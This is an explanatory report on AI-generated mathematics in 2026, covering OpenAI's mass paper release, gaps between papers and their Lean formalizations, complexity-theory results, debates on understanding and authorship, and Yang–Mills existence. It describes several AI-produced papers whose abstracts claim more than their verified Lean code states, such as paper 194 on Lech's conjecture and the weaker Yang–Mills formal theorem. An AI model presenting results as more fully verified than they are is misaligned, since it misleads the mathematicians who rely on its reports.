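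Both numbers come from the same kind of calculation. One writes F as a sum of waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k = (k₁, k₂). To get φ, one divides the size of each wave by a multiple of (√2 − 1)k₁ + k₂. This number is zero only for k = (0, 0), which the average of zero excludes, but it can be as small as about 1/|k|, so the division can enlarge a wave by a factor of about |k|. Taking m derivatives multiplies it by up to |k|^m more. On the other hand, if one has a bound on the first m + s derivatives of F, its waves shrink at least as fast as |k|^(−m−s). The waves in the m-th derivatives of φ therefore have a size of at most about

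|k| · |k|^m · |k|^(−m−s) = |k|^(1−s).

In two dimensions, the sum of these sizes is finite only if the exponent is below −2. The paper uses s = 4 and sums |k|⁻³, while the code uses s = 5 and sums |k|⁻⁴. Both sums are finite, but the code assumes control of one more derivative, so it proves a weaker bound.

Despite this mismatch, the paper's argument for its bound is standard and appears to be right. Lean accepts the final theorem, so the weaker bound is enough to prove it. But Lean has not checked the bound printed in the paper, and a mathematician who wants to reuse that bound has to rely on the paper's written argument.

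In a second mismatch, the code proves a step by a different method from the paper's. To show that no smooth solution exists for all time, OpenAI has to rule out a second solution that has the same force but stays smooth while the first one breaks down. It uses a lemma that any two such solutions have the same velocity. One step in proving the lemma is to bound an effect of the pressure near the edge of a large ball. The paper's bound depends only on the size of the difference between the two velocities, while the code's bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies. The paper cites a known theorem from harmonic analysis for this step. The code avoids that theorem by moving to another setting, where the fact it needs is easy to prove. The code's bound doesn't imply the paper's, so Lean has checked neither the paper's statement of this step nor its argument for it.

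None of this casts doubt on the theorem that Lean checked. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong, only that it needs the same scrutiny as any other paper. OpenAI describes its code repository, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, as containing formalizations of the "results" in its papers, and lists statements C and D for every positive viscosity. This is consistent with their view, since the description covers the theorems and leaves open whether the Lean proofs match the written ones.

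ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra, identified each discrepancy in a little over three minutes when asked about these two passages, though confirming them by hand took far longer. OpenAI had used GPT-6 Astra to write the formalization, so it could have run the same comparison before publishing and listed the differences. Bastounis and colleagues expect to find more mismatches, and think substantial ones are very likely in OpenAI's companion proof about the Euler equations, which they have examined only briefly.

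They also argue that faithful translation is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop, which no algorithm can solve. Mathematical prose is often ambiguous, and they show that settling what a sentence means can require solving an arbitrarily hard problem of this kind. This worst-case result rules out a program that translates every possible text correctly, but we can infer little from it about how well a person or a model can translate an ordinary paper.

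One remedy is to write the paper from the Lean proof, as the researchers did for the Erdős problem on distinct multiples. Bastounis and colleagues rightly object that somebody must then check the translation from Lean into prose, but the paper at least starts from an argument that is known to work.

### Counting 722 papers

On October 6 OpenAI released 722 more papers, produced with the same internal model. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reports that they fall into 372 families of results and that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. A typical result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, far less than the Navier–Stokes proof, which used thousands of agents. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), the company said that the results "either resolve or make substantial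 progress on" open problems. Leech and colleagues report that the papers claim full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%.

News reports rounded the 372 results to "more than 350" in The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) and to "nearly 400" in Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Verge. The figures for Lean code also differ because people counted different things.

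| Number | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 722 | Papers in the original release | Constantin |
| 719 | Papers in OpenAI's later count, which fits the removal of three | Signal Desk |
| 372 | Families of results, roughly one per open problem | Constantin |
| 300 | "Top-line results" that OpenAI said it had formalized | Signal Desk |
| About 325 | Papers with some Lean code (around 45% of 722) | Xena Project |
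| 290 | Theorems with Lean code | Xena Project |
| About 38 | Those of the 290 whose code does not state the paper's main theorem | Xena Project |

The 300 results are 42% of the 719 papers. Leech and colleagues give 42% as a share of the 372 problems, but that would be only about 156 results, so they probably used the wrong total. The gap between about 325 papers and 290 theorems is harder to explain, though a single formalization may cover results from more than one paper.

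OpenAI also disclosed that it had given the model about 4,000 problems, a number that companies seldom publish. The 372 results are about 9% of that total, and the claimed full solutions are about 6%. Neither figure measures confirmed solutions. Outsiders also cannot judge how hard the other 91% of the problems were, because OpenAI did not list all the problems it had tried.

### Three withdrawals

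OpenAI warned at the start that some results without a Lean version could have problems, and promised to fix them quickly and keep every earlier version public. By October 8 it had removed three papers over a sign error and revised more than a dozen others. Kevin Buzzard notes in his Xena Project post that none of the three had Lean code. Lean would have caught the sign error if the code had included that step.

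By October 10, Leech and colleagues had counted 14 repaired papers besides the three withdrawn ones, and called this normal for mathematics at the frontier. These 17 papers are a little over 2% of the release, well below the error rates that Rivin's program reported for arXiv papers. But the comparison is biased in OpenAI's favor, because readers had had only four days to find errors and could find them only in the papers they had read.

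An error in one of these papers may also affect others. The release includes a 62-page paper on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether any algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, if it has a solution in fractions. The paper's proof depends on two others in the release, so a referee must check all three or take two of them on trust.

### Lech's conjecture and Corollary 5.4

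A paper with Lean code can still have an unchecked main theorem. Buzzard reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, let alone prove it. Some of this code proves only intermediate results. He suspects that OpenAI published before finishing all the formalizations and included what it had.

His example is paper 194, which announces a proof of Lech's conjecture, a question in commutative algebra open since 1960. The conjecture concerns multiplicity, a number that measures how badly a curve, surface or higher-dimensional shape fails to be smooth at a point. A smooth point has multiplicity 1. The curve y² = x³ has a sharp tip at the origin, where its multiplicity is 2 because the lowest-degree term in its equation, y², has degree 2.

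Christer Lech asked how multiplicity behaves when one shape maps to another. It can certainly go down. The map that sends a number t to the point (t², t³) wraps a smooth line onto the curve y² = x³, since (t³)² = (t²)³. The line has multiplicity 1 at t = 0, and the point it lands on has multiplicity 2. But this map is not flat, which roughly means that the points lying over each point of the target do not vary in a regular way. Lech conjectured that under a flat map the source is always at least as singular as the target. In algebraic terms, if R → S is a flat local map of Noetherian local rings, then

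e(R) ≤ e(S),

where e is the multiplicity. R describes the target near a point and S describes the source.

Paper 194 claims this inequality in every dimension and for every residue field and characteristic (two properties of the number systems involved). The main theorem in the Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard considers the corollary an impressive achievement in itself, but it is not Lech's conjecture. If the code compiles and passes the usual tests, the corollary is true, but the conjecture still depends on the written proof.

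Running more software on this code would not reveal the difference. OpenAI put the formal statement in a folder of challenge files for Comparator, which would confirm that the code proves that statement. But Comparator has no access to the paper's abstract, so a person who knows the subject, or at least a second AI system, has to notice that the abstract's claim is stronger than the formal statement.

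Buzzard adds that OpenAI supplied some Lean code with each paper but never claimed that the code stated every main theorem. This is hard to reconcile with the 300 formalized "top-line results" that Signal Desk attributes to the company. If a top-line result is a main theorem, then by Buzzard's count only about 252 of the 300 were formalized. OpenAI could have helped readers by listing next to each paper which of its numbered theorems Lean had checked.

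Specialists may find other cases as they read the papers in their own fields. A mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) believes that the main theorem is also missing from the code for a paper on the homotopy hypothesis, a proposal for describing the shapes of spaces in algebraic terms. Avigad and colleagues found that many of the papers differ from their code in subtle or significant ways.

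### Who has time to read them?

Even if all the remaining 252 formalizations are sound, Lean has checked the main theorems of only about a third of the papers. The rest need human referees. First Proof's October round took 1.2 working days of specialist time per answer. At that pace, 722 papers would take one specialist nearly 900 working days. The true figure is surely higher, because First Proof's problems had short proofs, while one paper in OpenAI's release is 199 pages long.

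The writing makes the papers slower to check. Brendan Hassett of Brown University told The Verge that the paper he knew best made little sense on a quick read, according to Signal Desk. Another post by theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes Melissa Lee of Monash University about a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it "straight into the bin". Journals normally protect referees by sending bad writing back to the author, but the author of these papers is a company that has moved on to other things, and readers still want to know whether the theorem is true.

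Buzzard described three choices for a mathematician whose problem appears in the release: read a paper that may be wrong, wait for someone else to read it, or wait for a formalization. Any of these is reasonable for one person, but if everyone waits, nobody finds the errors. Meanwhile, a doctoral student working on the same problem does not know whether to continue. Several mathematicians told The Verge that the release had undone colleagues' grant proposals and research programmes, but some of the problems these addressed may still be open.

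The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release and wrote that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done". Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, dismisses this complaint and compares it to G. H. Hardy asking Srinivasa Ramanujan who had wanted all those identities. He is right that mathematicians rarely wait to be asked before proving theorems. But OpenAI released 722 items at once, far more than Ramanujan sent Hardy, and the association's complaint is stronger as an objection to the unpaid refereeing than to the theorems.

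An independent panel, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, had tried to prevent some of these problems. In guidelines dated September 29, it asked AI companies to stop testing hard problems on private models and to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result. OpenAI followed part of this advice. It disclosed the average computing time and the number of problems attempted, and said it would pay for workshops and conferences on AI-produced results. But it used an unreleased model and published prompts for only ten of the results, as Leech and colleagues note. The mathematicians advising OpenAI described the release as only a beginning.

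Benjamin Friedman of the Université du Québec à Montréal objects to people calling the problems solved on the day of the release. He writes in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that he believes theorems verified in Lean but regards this as close to an appeal to authority, because he has not convinced himself of them. That standard is too strict for a theorem whose statement and code experts have examined, since mathematicians have always used results they never checked themselves. His objection to the timing is much stronger, because OpenAI's release treats a result as established if the code is valid and its formal statement matches the paper's, and on October 6 nobody outside the company had compared the two statements.

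Among the results released with Lean code, outsiders quickly checked the most prominent, a theorem that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the function, and someone outside OpenAI had repeated the Lean check by October 10. On November 12, more than five weeks after the release, Buzzard wrote that mathematicians had still not systematically checked most of the other formalizations against his four questions. He had no reason to think that the remaining checks would fail.

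Avigad and colleagues do not think AI results have to be released this way. They praise OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture and Anthropic's work on the density of the zeta function's zeros, because these results added to mathematical understanding and other mathematicians later built on them.

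## Complexity theory: proofs that specialists read, and the demand for understanding

Most of OpenAI's October papers still lacked readers, but specialists in computational complexity, the study of how many steps a computation needs, were already explaining, re-proving and extending some of the AI results in their field. Their work went well beyond a Lean check, and it bears on a wider dispute about what mathematicians want from a proof once they know that the theorem is true.

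### A conjecture about influence

Peter Shor's 1994 quantum algorithm exploits a hidden repeating pattern to factor large numbers, and no known method for ordinary computers comes close to its speed. Random data almost never contain such a pattern. In 2009 Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed a conjecture about polynomials that, if true, would rule out exponential quantum speedups on yes-or-no questions about random data. They measured speed by how many times a computer has to read its input, a string of zeros and ones.

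On November 6, 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof produced by its harness, which ran a non-public Anthropic model. The harness found a complete argument on the third day of a run and later improved the result twice. Lean accepted the final version.

The conjecture concerns polynomials whose variables are all 0 or 1 and whose value stays between 0 and 1. The influence of a variable is the change in the polynomial's value when that variable flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives this example:

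f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so x₄ has influence 0.25. By the same reasoning, x₃ has influence 0.01. Flipping x₁ changes f by 0.2, but only when x₂ = 1, so its influence is half of 0.04, or 0.02.

The theorem is that if a polynomial has degree d and variance v, some variable has an influence of at least a fixed power of v/d, however many variables there are. A majority vote among an odd number n of people shows why the degree matters. When n is large, no single vote has much influence, even though the outcome varies a great deal. This is consistent with the theorem because the polynomial that describes the vote has degree n.

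If a quantum computer reads its input T times, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial in the input bits, with degree d at most 2T. An ordinary computer can estimate this probability by reading the bit with the most influence, substituting its value into the polynomial, and repeating until the polynomial hardly varies. The influences of all the bits initially add up to at most d, and reading a bit lowers this total by that bit's influence on average. If every bit the computer reads has influence at least w, it needs at most d/w readings on average. The theorem keeps 1/w below a fixed power of d, so the number of readings grows like a power of T instead of exponentially.

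### Four readers and an earlier mistake

In 2019 Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein posted a 19-page proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture that turned out to be wrong. Aaronson had called it approachable and clear in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, before he had studied it. He had not understood PSI's proof either when he wrote about it in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), but he gave two reasons for believing it: Lean had certified it, and human experts had gone over it and understood it.

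Four of those experts are Guy Blanc of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan of Stanford. In August they had proved a special case of the conjecture's prediction about quantum computers. PSI shared its proof with them before the announcement, and their exposition is dated November 7. In *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) organize the argument around four main steps and relate each one to earlier mathematics.

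The idea starts from certificates. A certificate for an input is a set of its bits that determines the result. In a majority vote among three bits, the first two bits of 110 are a certificate, because the result is 1 whatever the third bit is. If two inputs have different results, their certificates must share a bit on which they disagree, or a single input could match both and have two results. When certificates are small, the disagreement between each pair can occur at only a few bits, which suggests that some bits matter a lot.

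Polynomials with values between 0 and 1 require a weighted version of a certificate, called a fractional certificate. Shachar Lovett and Jiapeng Zhang had shown that low-degree polynomials have small fractional certificates. The missing step was to get from small certificates to a bit with large influence. The new result that does this is called the certificate-influence inequality by Blanc and colleagues, who derive it from an inequality about all pairs of inputs. That inequality follows from two "routing" lemmas, the deeper of which depends on the determinants of two matrices and is related to a lemma of David Reimer's from probability theory.

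The exposition does not optimize its bounds, and its exponents are weaker than PSI's. Confidence in PSI's stronger bound, an influence of about 1/d⁶ when the variance is constant, therefore still depends on the original paper and its Lean code. Blanc and colleagues disclose that they used Anthropic's public models, though neither Anthropic nor PSI paid them. This matters less than it would for an unreadable proof, because other specialists can judge each step of the exposition themselves.

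Experts also had to correct misreadings of the theorem. Pedro Domingos of the University of Washington wrote on X that "the dream of quantum supremacy is dead". According to Aaronson, the theorem excludes only a kind of speedup that he and Ambainis already thought impossible. It does not affect Shor's algorithm. Yamakawa and Zhandry showed in 2022 that, even on random data, a quantum computer can be exponentially faster when the task is to find something rather than to answer yes or no. Lean had certified the theorem, but that could not have prevented this misunderstanding.

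### Proving 9/4 again

Multiplying two n × n matrices in the usual way takes n³ multiplications, n for each of the n² entries in the answer. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. One can divide a larger matrix into four blocks, apply his trick to the blocks, and then do the same inside each block. When n = 2ᵏ this takes

7ᵏ = n^(log₂ 7) ≈ n^2.81

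multiplications. The exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω, is the smallest power that such methods can approach. It cannot be less than 2, because the answer has n² entries, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2. According to Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), Google DeepMind had brought the known upper limit down to 2.37117 by August 2026.

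In October OpenAI lowered the upper bound on the exponent of matrix multiplication to 9/4, or 2.25, for matrices of complex numbers, with a Lean proof. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, reports that Rafael Pass found an independent, constructive proof. Houxi Lü extended the key step to number systems of every characteristic (the number of times one must add 1 to itself to get 0, or zero if that never happens). Alimzhan Amanov, Maxim van den Berg and Jeroen Zuiddam then proved the same bound over every field, meaning every number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. At the end of October Amir Shpilka posted *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026), which explains the method and gives an explicit algorithm.

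De Millo and colleagues described this kind of activity in 1979 as the way mathematicians come to believe a theorem. A referee looks for mistakes in one argument, but a different proof gives a reason to believe the theorem even if that argument is wrong. All these researchers already knew the answer and could read OpenAI's paper, so their work does not show that they would have found the method themselves. That does not weaken their proofs as evidence that the theorem is true. Extending the result to every field also takes some understanding, because one has to see which steps relied on special properties of complex numbers.

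All of this work concerned the upper bound, so it showed that matrices can be multiplied this quickly but left open whether a faster method exists. Amanov and colleagues proved that OpenAI's type of argument cannot prove a bound below 9/4, but a different type might.

### The lower bound

On November 24 OpenAI ruled that out with a 111-page paper proving that ω is exactly 9/4 over every field. Its main theorem also gives a bound for each size of matrix. For n ≥ 2, any circuit of arithmetic operations needs at least

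n^(9/4) / 2

multiplications or divisions, even if additions cost nothing. At n = 16 this is only 256, the number of entries in the answer. It overtakes the best earlier bound, roughly 2.5n², once n exceeds about 625, and after that the gap keeps growing.

The proof is by contradiction and concerns networks of small calculations that test whether all the words in a list are different. If some method multiplied matrices with an exponent below 9/4, one could use it to compress these networks repeatedly. But a separate theorem limits how small they can become, and repeated compression would eventually break that limit.

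Lean has checked that ω = 9/4, but the formal statement covers only computations without division and leaves out the explicit bound n^(9/4)/2. Strassen showed in 1973 that forbidding division does not change the exponent over infinite fields. By November 30, Maier knew of no specialist who had publicly assessed the written argument. The little-known website Go Check Yourself has since repeated part of the formal check. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) reports that two kernels accepted the code for the theorem about lists of words. No outsider had yet found another proof of the lower bound, so readers have much more human work to draw on for the October half of the result than for the November half.

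The lower bound also counts only arithmetic operations on whole entries. Bill Gasarch, who writes the Computational Complexity blog with Lance Fortnow, points out that nobody has proved a similar bound for circuits that work on individual bits. Such a circuit might still be faster, although he thinks most experts would bet against it.

### VP ≠ VNP, twice in one day

The determinant of a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) is ad − bc, and its permanent is ad + bc. For an n × n matrix, both are sums of n! products, one for each way to pick an entry from every row without using a column twice. Half of the products in the determinant have a minus sign, while none in the permanent do. This difference seems to make the permanent much harder to compute. Computing the determinant takes a number of additions and multiplications that grows like a power of n, but the best known methods for the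 permanent need about 2ⁿ.

In the late 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that no circuit of polynomial size can compute the permanent. A circuit is a sequence of additions and multiplications that can reuse earlier results. VP is roughly the class of polynomials that such small circuits can compute. VNP contains VP, and the permanent is among its hardest members, so the conjecture is that VP ≠ VNP. The number system must not have characteristic 2, because there plus and minus are the same and the permanent equals the determinant.

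Anthropic released a proof on November 23, 2026, and OpenAI released another later that day. Both came with Lean versions. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, compares the bounds. Up to constants in the exponents, a circuit for the permanent needs at least this many operations:

| Proof | Lower bound | The same bound as a power of n |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2^((log n)^(4/3)) | n^((log n)^(1/3)) |
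| OpenAI | 2^((log n)^(5/4)) | n^((log n)^(1/4)) |

Both exponents of n grow without limit, though extremely slowly, so both bounds eventually exceed every polynomial. With logarithms to base 2 and the constants set to 1, Anthropic's bound reaches n¹⁶ and OpenAI's reaches n⁸ only when n is 2⁴⁰⁹⁶. OpenAI's proof confirms that VP ≠ VNP, but its bound is weaker than Anthropic's, so it does not confirm the exponent 4/3.

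Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) outlines Anthropic's argument. The argument splits the problem into two cases using a variant of Strassen's asymptotic spectrum, a theory for comparing how much computation algebraic calculations require as they grow. One case uses the rank of matrices. The other uses diagonalization, which means constructing an object that differs from every item on a list. Georg Cantor used this method to show that the real numbers can't all be listed. Aaronson's first impression was that both companies' proofs compress a calculation and then use diagonalization to finish.

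The two proofs look less independent than their separate authorship suggests. Anthropic published first, and Aaronson's account of the order does not settle whether OpenAI had already finished. If it had not, even the news that a proof existed would have been a useful hint. Both companies also train their models on much of the same literature, and OpenAI's October paper on matrix multiplication had just shown how useful the asymptotic spectrum could be. One would therefore expect the proofs to use similar methods.

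This hardly matters for the truth of the theorem, since each proof has its own Lean certificate. A second formalization is more useful as a check on the formal statement. Statements in complexity theory can be awkward to write in Lean. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) describes a textbook proof that relies on a computer being able to combine some strings of bits quickly. Fortnow had found this step too obvious to mention in an earlier post, but proving it in Lean for a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, is very laborious. Arithmetic circuits are simpler, but somebody still has to define their size and the two classes correctly. Two teams that write these definitions separately are unlikely to make the same mistake, and a Lean proof that their statements are equivalent would be an easy further check.

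A similar duplication in October led to something more useful to readers. OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, which says that any algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle with n yes-or-no variables, needs time at least 2^(cn) for some fixed c > 0. Its algorithm takes time of roughly

2^(n log log n / √(log n)),

and the exponent eventually falls below every fixed multiple of n. Anthropic then released its own paper. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali followed with proofs that gave up the best bounds for the sake of simplicity, and Fortnow recommends O'Donnell's to anyone who wants to understand the result. OpenAI also arranged for three complexity theorists to verify and study its proof. Two of them, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi, had introduced the hypothesis in 1999.

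Specialists who agree that VP ≠ VNP is true can still disagree about what it means for P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Fortnow points out that arithmetic circuits may be much weaker than ordinary ones. One can quickly test whether an arithmetic circuit computes anything other than zero by feeding it random numbers, but nobody knows a fast way to test whether even a very simple circuit of ANDs and ORs ever outputs "true". He concluded on November 24 that P versus NP "remains far out of reach for man or machine". The next day Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote that for the first time he felt a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off.

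### How far a result has been digested

On the day of the Riemann announcement, Terence Tao ranked three AI-assisted results by how well people had digested them. In Torres's summary, the list starts with a readable proof that the Euler equations of fluid flow can break down without any external force. Next is a readable but incomplete argument that the Navier–Stokes equations can do the same, a question OpenAI's September theorem left open. The Riemann proof, which existed only in Lean, is last. Ranking by certainty would put the Riemann proof first and the incomplete argument last. The Aaronson–Ambainis theorem does very well by Tao's measure because it has both a Lean proof and an exposition by people who understand it.

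In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, turned this concern into a criticism of AI companies. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they write that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. They think companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. The proxy used to work fairly well because people who found a proof nearly always understood it. Thurston had already argued in 1994 that the purpose of mathematics was understanding.

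Kevin Buzzard writes in Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026) that experts have known for decades that prize-winning theorems bring new understanding. He disagrees with people on social media who suspect that mathematicians made understanding a goal only after AI began to beat them at proving theorems. He passes on an example from the Fields medallist Peter Scholze about elliptic curves, a type of equation whose rank measures how rich its supply of solutions in fractions is. When Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun found a curve of rank 29, they explained the geometry behind it. The newer record curves, of ranks 30 and 31, came as bare equations, and Scholze said of them, "We didn't learn anything really".

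Scholze says that he will not use AI and Buzzard is excited about the future of the field, but they largely agree about what AI proofs lack. Buzzard concedes that a typical AI proof comes with a badly written paper or none, and that its Lean version gives enormous confidence but little clue where the new ideas are. Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem overtook a project for which Buzzard had a grant. But he had also promised a document that would let people explore the modern proof, and he doubted that Anthropic would write one.

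Like a proof assistant's kernel, a person can check a proof without understanding it. As a new graduate student in 1985, Fortnow spent many hours verifying every step of a manuscript by Johan Håstad. When he began to present it, his adviser, Michael Sipser, stopped him and asked for the intuition instead of the details. "I had nothing," Fortnow recalls in Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026). He understood the result only years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof.

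The October release included a harder text for complexity theorists, a proof of the unique games conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems even a good approximate answer is hard to find. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for much of her career, found OpenAI's paper impossible to read without AI help, according to a post by her husband, Aaronson (2026). Its central construction seemed to her like "alien craziness", and she had to ask OpenAI's model Astra to assemble a basic claim from pieces scattered through the paper. Fortnow asked Claude for a clearer version and got one. Gasarch expects people to eventually write enlightening accounts of such proofs, but he says several times in Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) that this will take time.

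The medallists' complaint therefore applies most strongly to releases that leave this work to others. PSI also pursued a famous problem, but it gave the proof to specialists in advance, so readers had a good explanation within a day or two of the announcement. A company could routinely do the same, at least for its most important results, and still compete to solve famous problems.

### Trusting a certificate

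Most people who believe a Lean-verified theorem have not run Lean, and fewer still have read the code. They rely on the word of people who say that they ran the check and that the formal statement is right. In his essay for Proofs and Prompts, Benjamin Friedman objects to this appeal to authority, and not only because of the risk of error. He borrows an example from David Bessis, who asks readers to try to picture a straight line that meets a circle in three points. When they fail, they become convinced that it can't happen, and they also improve their mental picture of circles. If Lean does the checking that a sceptical reader would have done, the reader learns that the theorem is true but doesn't get the understanding that comes from trying to refute it.

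This seems right as an account of how people learn mathematics, but it is a weaker reason to doubt Lean, because even specialists accept some written proofs on poorer testimony. Fortnow gave up on fully understanding the original proof of the PCP theorem, one of the central results in his field, and accepted it on the word of its authors and other readers. In 2013 Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number above 5 is a sum of three primes. It had problems, and his repairs took it past 500 pages. Anyone who relied on the theorem had to trust Helfgott and whoever had read him, until a formal version passed on November 10, 2026, as Quanta Magazine reports. Testimony about a Lean check is unusually good because any doubter with a large enough computer can repeat the check, and the only expertise anyone has to trust concerns the formal statement.

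Aaronson goes further and now assumes that any proof directly from OpenAI or Anthropic is correct unless he hears otherwise. This is sensible for theorems with a published Lean proof, but riskier for papers without one, since OpenAI withdrew three such papers within two days of its October release.

### Who signs the paper?

OpenAI names only itself as the author of its mathematics papers, while Anthropic lists its model Claude. Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026) reports that thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for humans. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* dates the declaration to June 2026, before most of the results discussed here. Friedman finds it highly unusual for a company to be named as the author of a mathematics paper. He thinks OpenAI leaves out the mathematicians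 it employs to show off its product.

The accounts of the Aaronson–Ambainis proof show how unsettled the conventions for assigning credit are. PSI writes that its research system found the proof. Blanc and colleagues write that David Turturean discovered it using that system and an Anthropic model. Aaronson congratulates Turturean, his colleague Jim Halverson, PSI and Claude.

Authorship also determines who answers for a paper, and the journal editors Greiffenhagen interviewed put that responsibility mainly on the author. A company can accept it, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its three faulty papers. But readers have no named person to write to when they are stuck on a step or find that the references omit an earlier result, as outside experts found with OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof. Claude can explain a step, but nobody can hold it to a promise to correct the paper.

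By late November about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some contribution from AI. Aaronson describes one that gives an algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the points of a network with the smallest total weight. The algorithm runs in time proportional to the network's size and makes no random choices. Complexity theorists had wanted one like it for decades. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song signed the paper and stated that AI had generated all of its main ideas. They had verified the argument and then worked to simplify and clarify it. A rule that only people can receive credit would credit these three with an algorithm that they say a model produced. But if all the credit went to the source of the ideas, mathematicians would get none for making a proof readable, which the Fields medallists say is the work the subject needs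 most.

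## Quantum Yang–Mills theory: is the theorem proved the one announced?

PSI showed its proof to four specialists before announcing it. Eleven days earlier, on October 26, 2026, OpenAI had tried something similar with three results. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and says the company asked outside experts, called shepherds, to organize groups that would make sense of them. DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026) lists the shepherds' tasks: understand and verify the proof, write a readable explanation, check which earlier work it cites, and decide how to release the material. One of the three results settled several conjectures in harmonic analysis, and another refuted the exponential-time hypothesis. The third was a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, on which much of particle physics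 rests, exists as a mathematical object.

Five physicists examined the Yang–Mills proof. They accepted it in November, but only after finding that the theorem OpenAI had written in Lean was slightly weaker than the one it had announced.

### Clocks and forces

Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills published their theory in 1954. According to 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026), versions of it describe every fundamental force except gravity.

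DoNews explains the idea with clocks. If everyone in the world sets their clock forward by an hour, the time difference between Beijing and Tokyo stays the same. If each city changes its clock by a different amount, a traveller needs a table of corrections to compare times in different cities. A Yang–Mills field is like such a table, because it gives a correction for every small step from any point in any direction.

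In electromagnetism a correction turns a single clock hand, and two turns have the same effect in either order. For the nuclear forces the corrections are matrices, and their order matters. If A_μ stands for the correction in direction μ, the strength of the field is

F_μν = ∂_μA_ν − ∂_νA_μ + A_μA_ν − A_νA_μ.

This measures how far off a clock is after a trip around a tiny square. In electromagnetism the last two terms cancel, which is why beams of light pass through each other. In the strong nuclear force they do not cancel, so the particles that carry it, called gluons, also act on one another. Pure Yang–Mills theory describes only these force-carrying particles, without quarks or other matter.

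### What it means for the theory to exist

To make a prediction, a quantum theory averages over every possible field. Each field has a weight of e^(−S), where

S = (1/4g²) ∫ |F|² d⁴x

and g is the strength of the force. (For this purpose, physicists treat time as a fourth direction of space.) Strong fields have a large S and therefore count for little. The trouble is that a field has a value at infinitely many points, and nobody knew how to define this average rigorously.

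Physicists work without a definition of a quantum field theory (QFT). In *Yang–Mills for mathematicians*, Chatterjee notes how accurate their predictions are and lists "What is a QFT?" as an open question in both physics and mathematics. 4 gravitons points out that physicists use well-tested approximations and simulations, so the gap seldom bothers them. A proof of existence is therefore unlikely to change many predictions, but it could help in a dispute over whether an approximation is valid.

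OpenAI's model built the theory from a lattice, as Antipov (2026) reports in *Нейросеть OpenAI поставила физиков в тупик*. Kenneth Wilson introduced lattice versions of these theories in 1974. One replaces spacetime with a four-dimensional grid of spacing a in a finite box, and puts an N × N matrix on each link between neighbouring points. Multiplying the matrices around a small square p gives

U_p = U₁U₂U₃⁻¹U₄⁻¹,

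which is the identity matrix if no field passes through the square. In Wilson's version, the weight of a whole arrangement is

exp(−(2N/g²) Σ_p (1 − Re tr U_p / N)),

where tr adds up a matrix's diagonal entries and Re takes the real part. There are finitely many links, so the average is an ordinary integral, and computers routinely estimate such integrals. To recover continuous, unlimited spacetime, one has to make the grid infinitely fine and the box infinitely large, and prove that the averages approach definite values. Antipov writes that earlier attempts ran into serious difficulty when they tried to shrink the grid.

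The value of g also has to change as the grid gets finer. In 1973 David Gross and Frank Wilczek, and independently David Politzer, discovered that the strong force weakens at short distances, a property called asymptotic freedom. To a first approximation,

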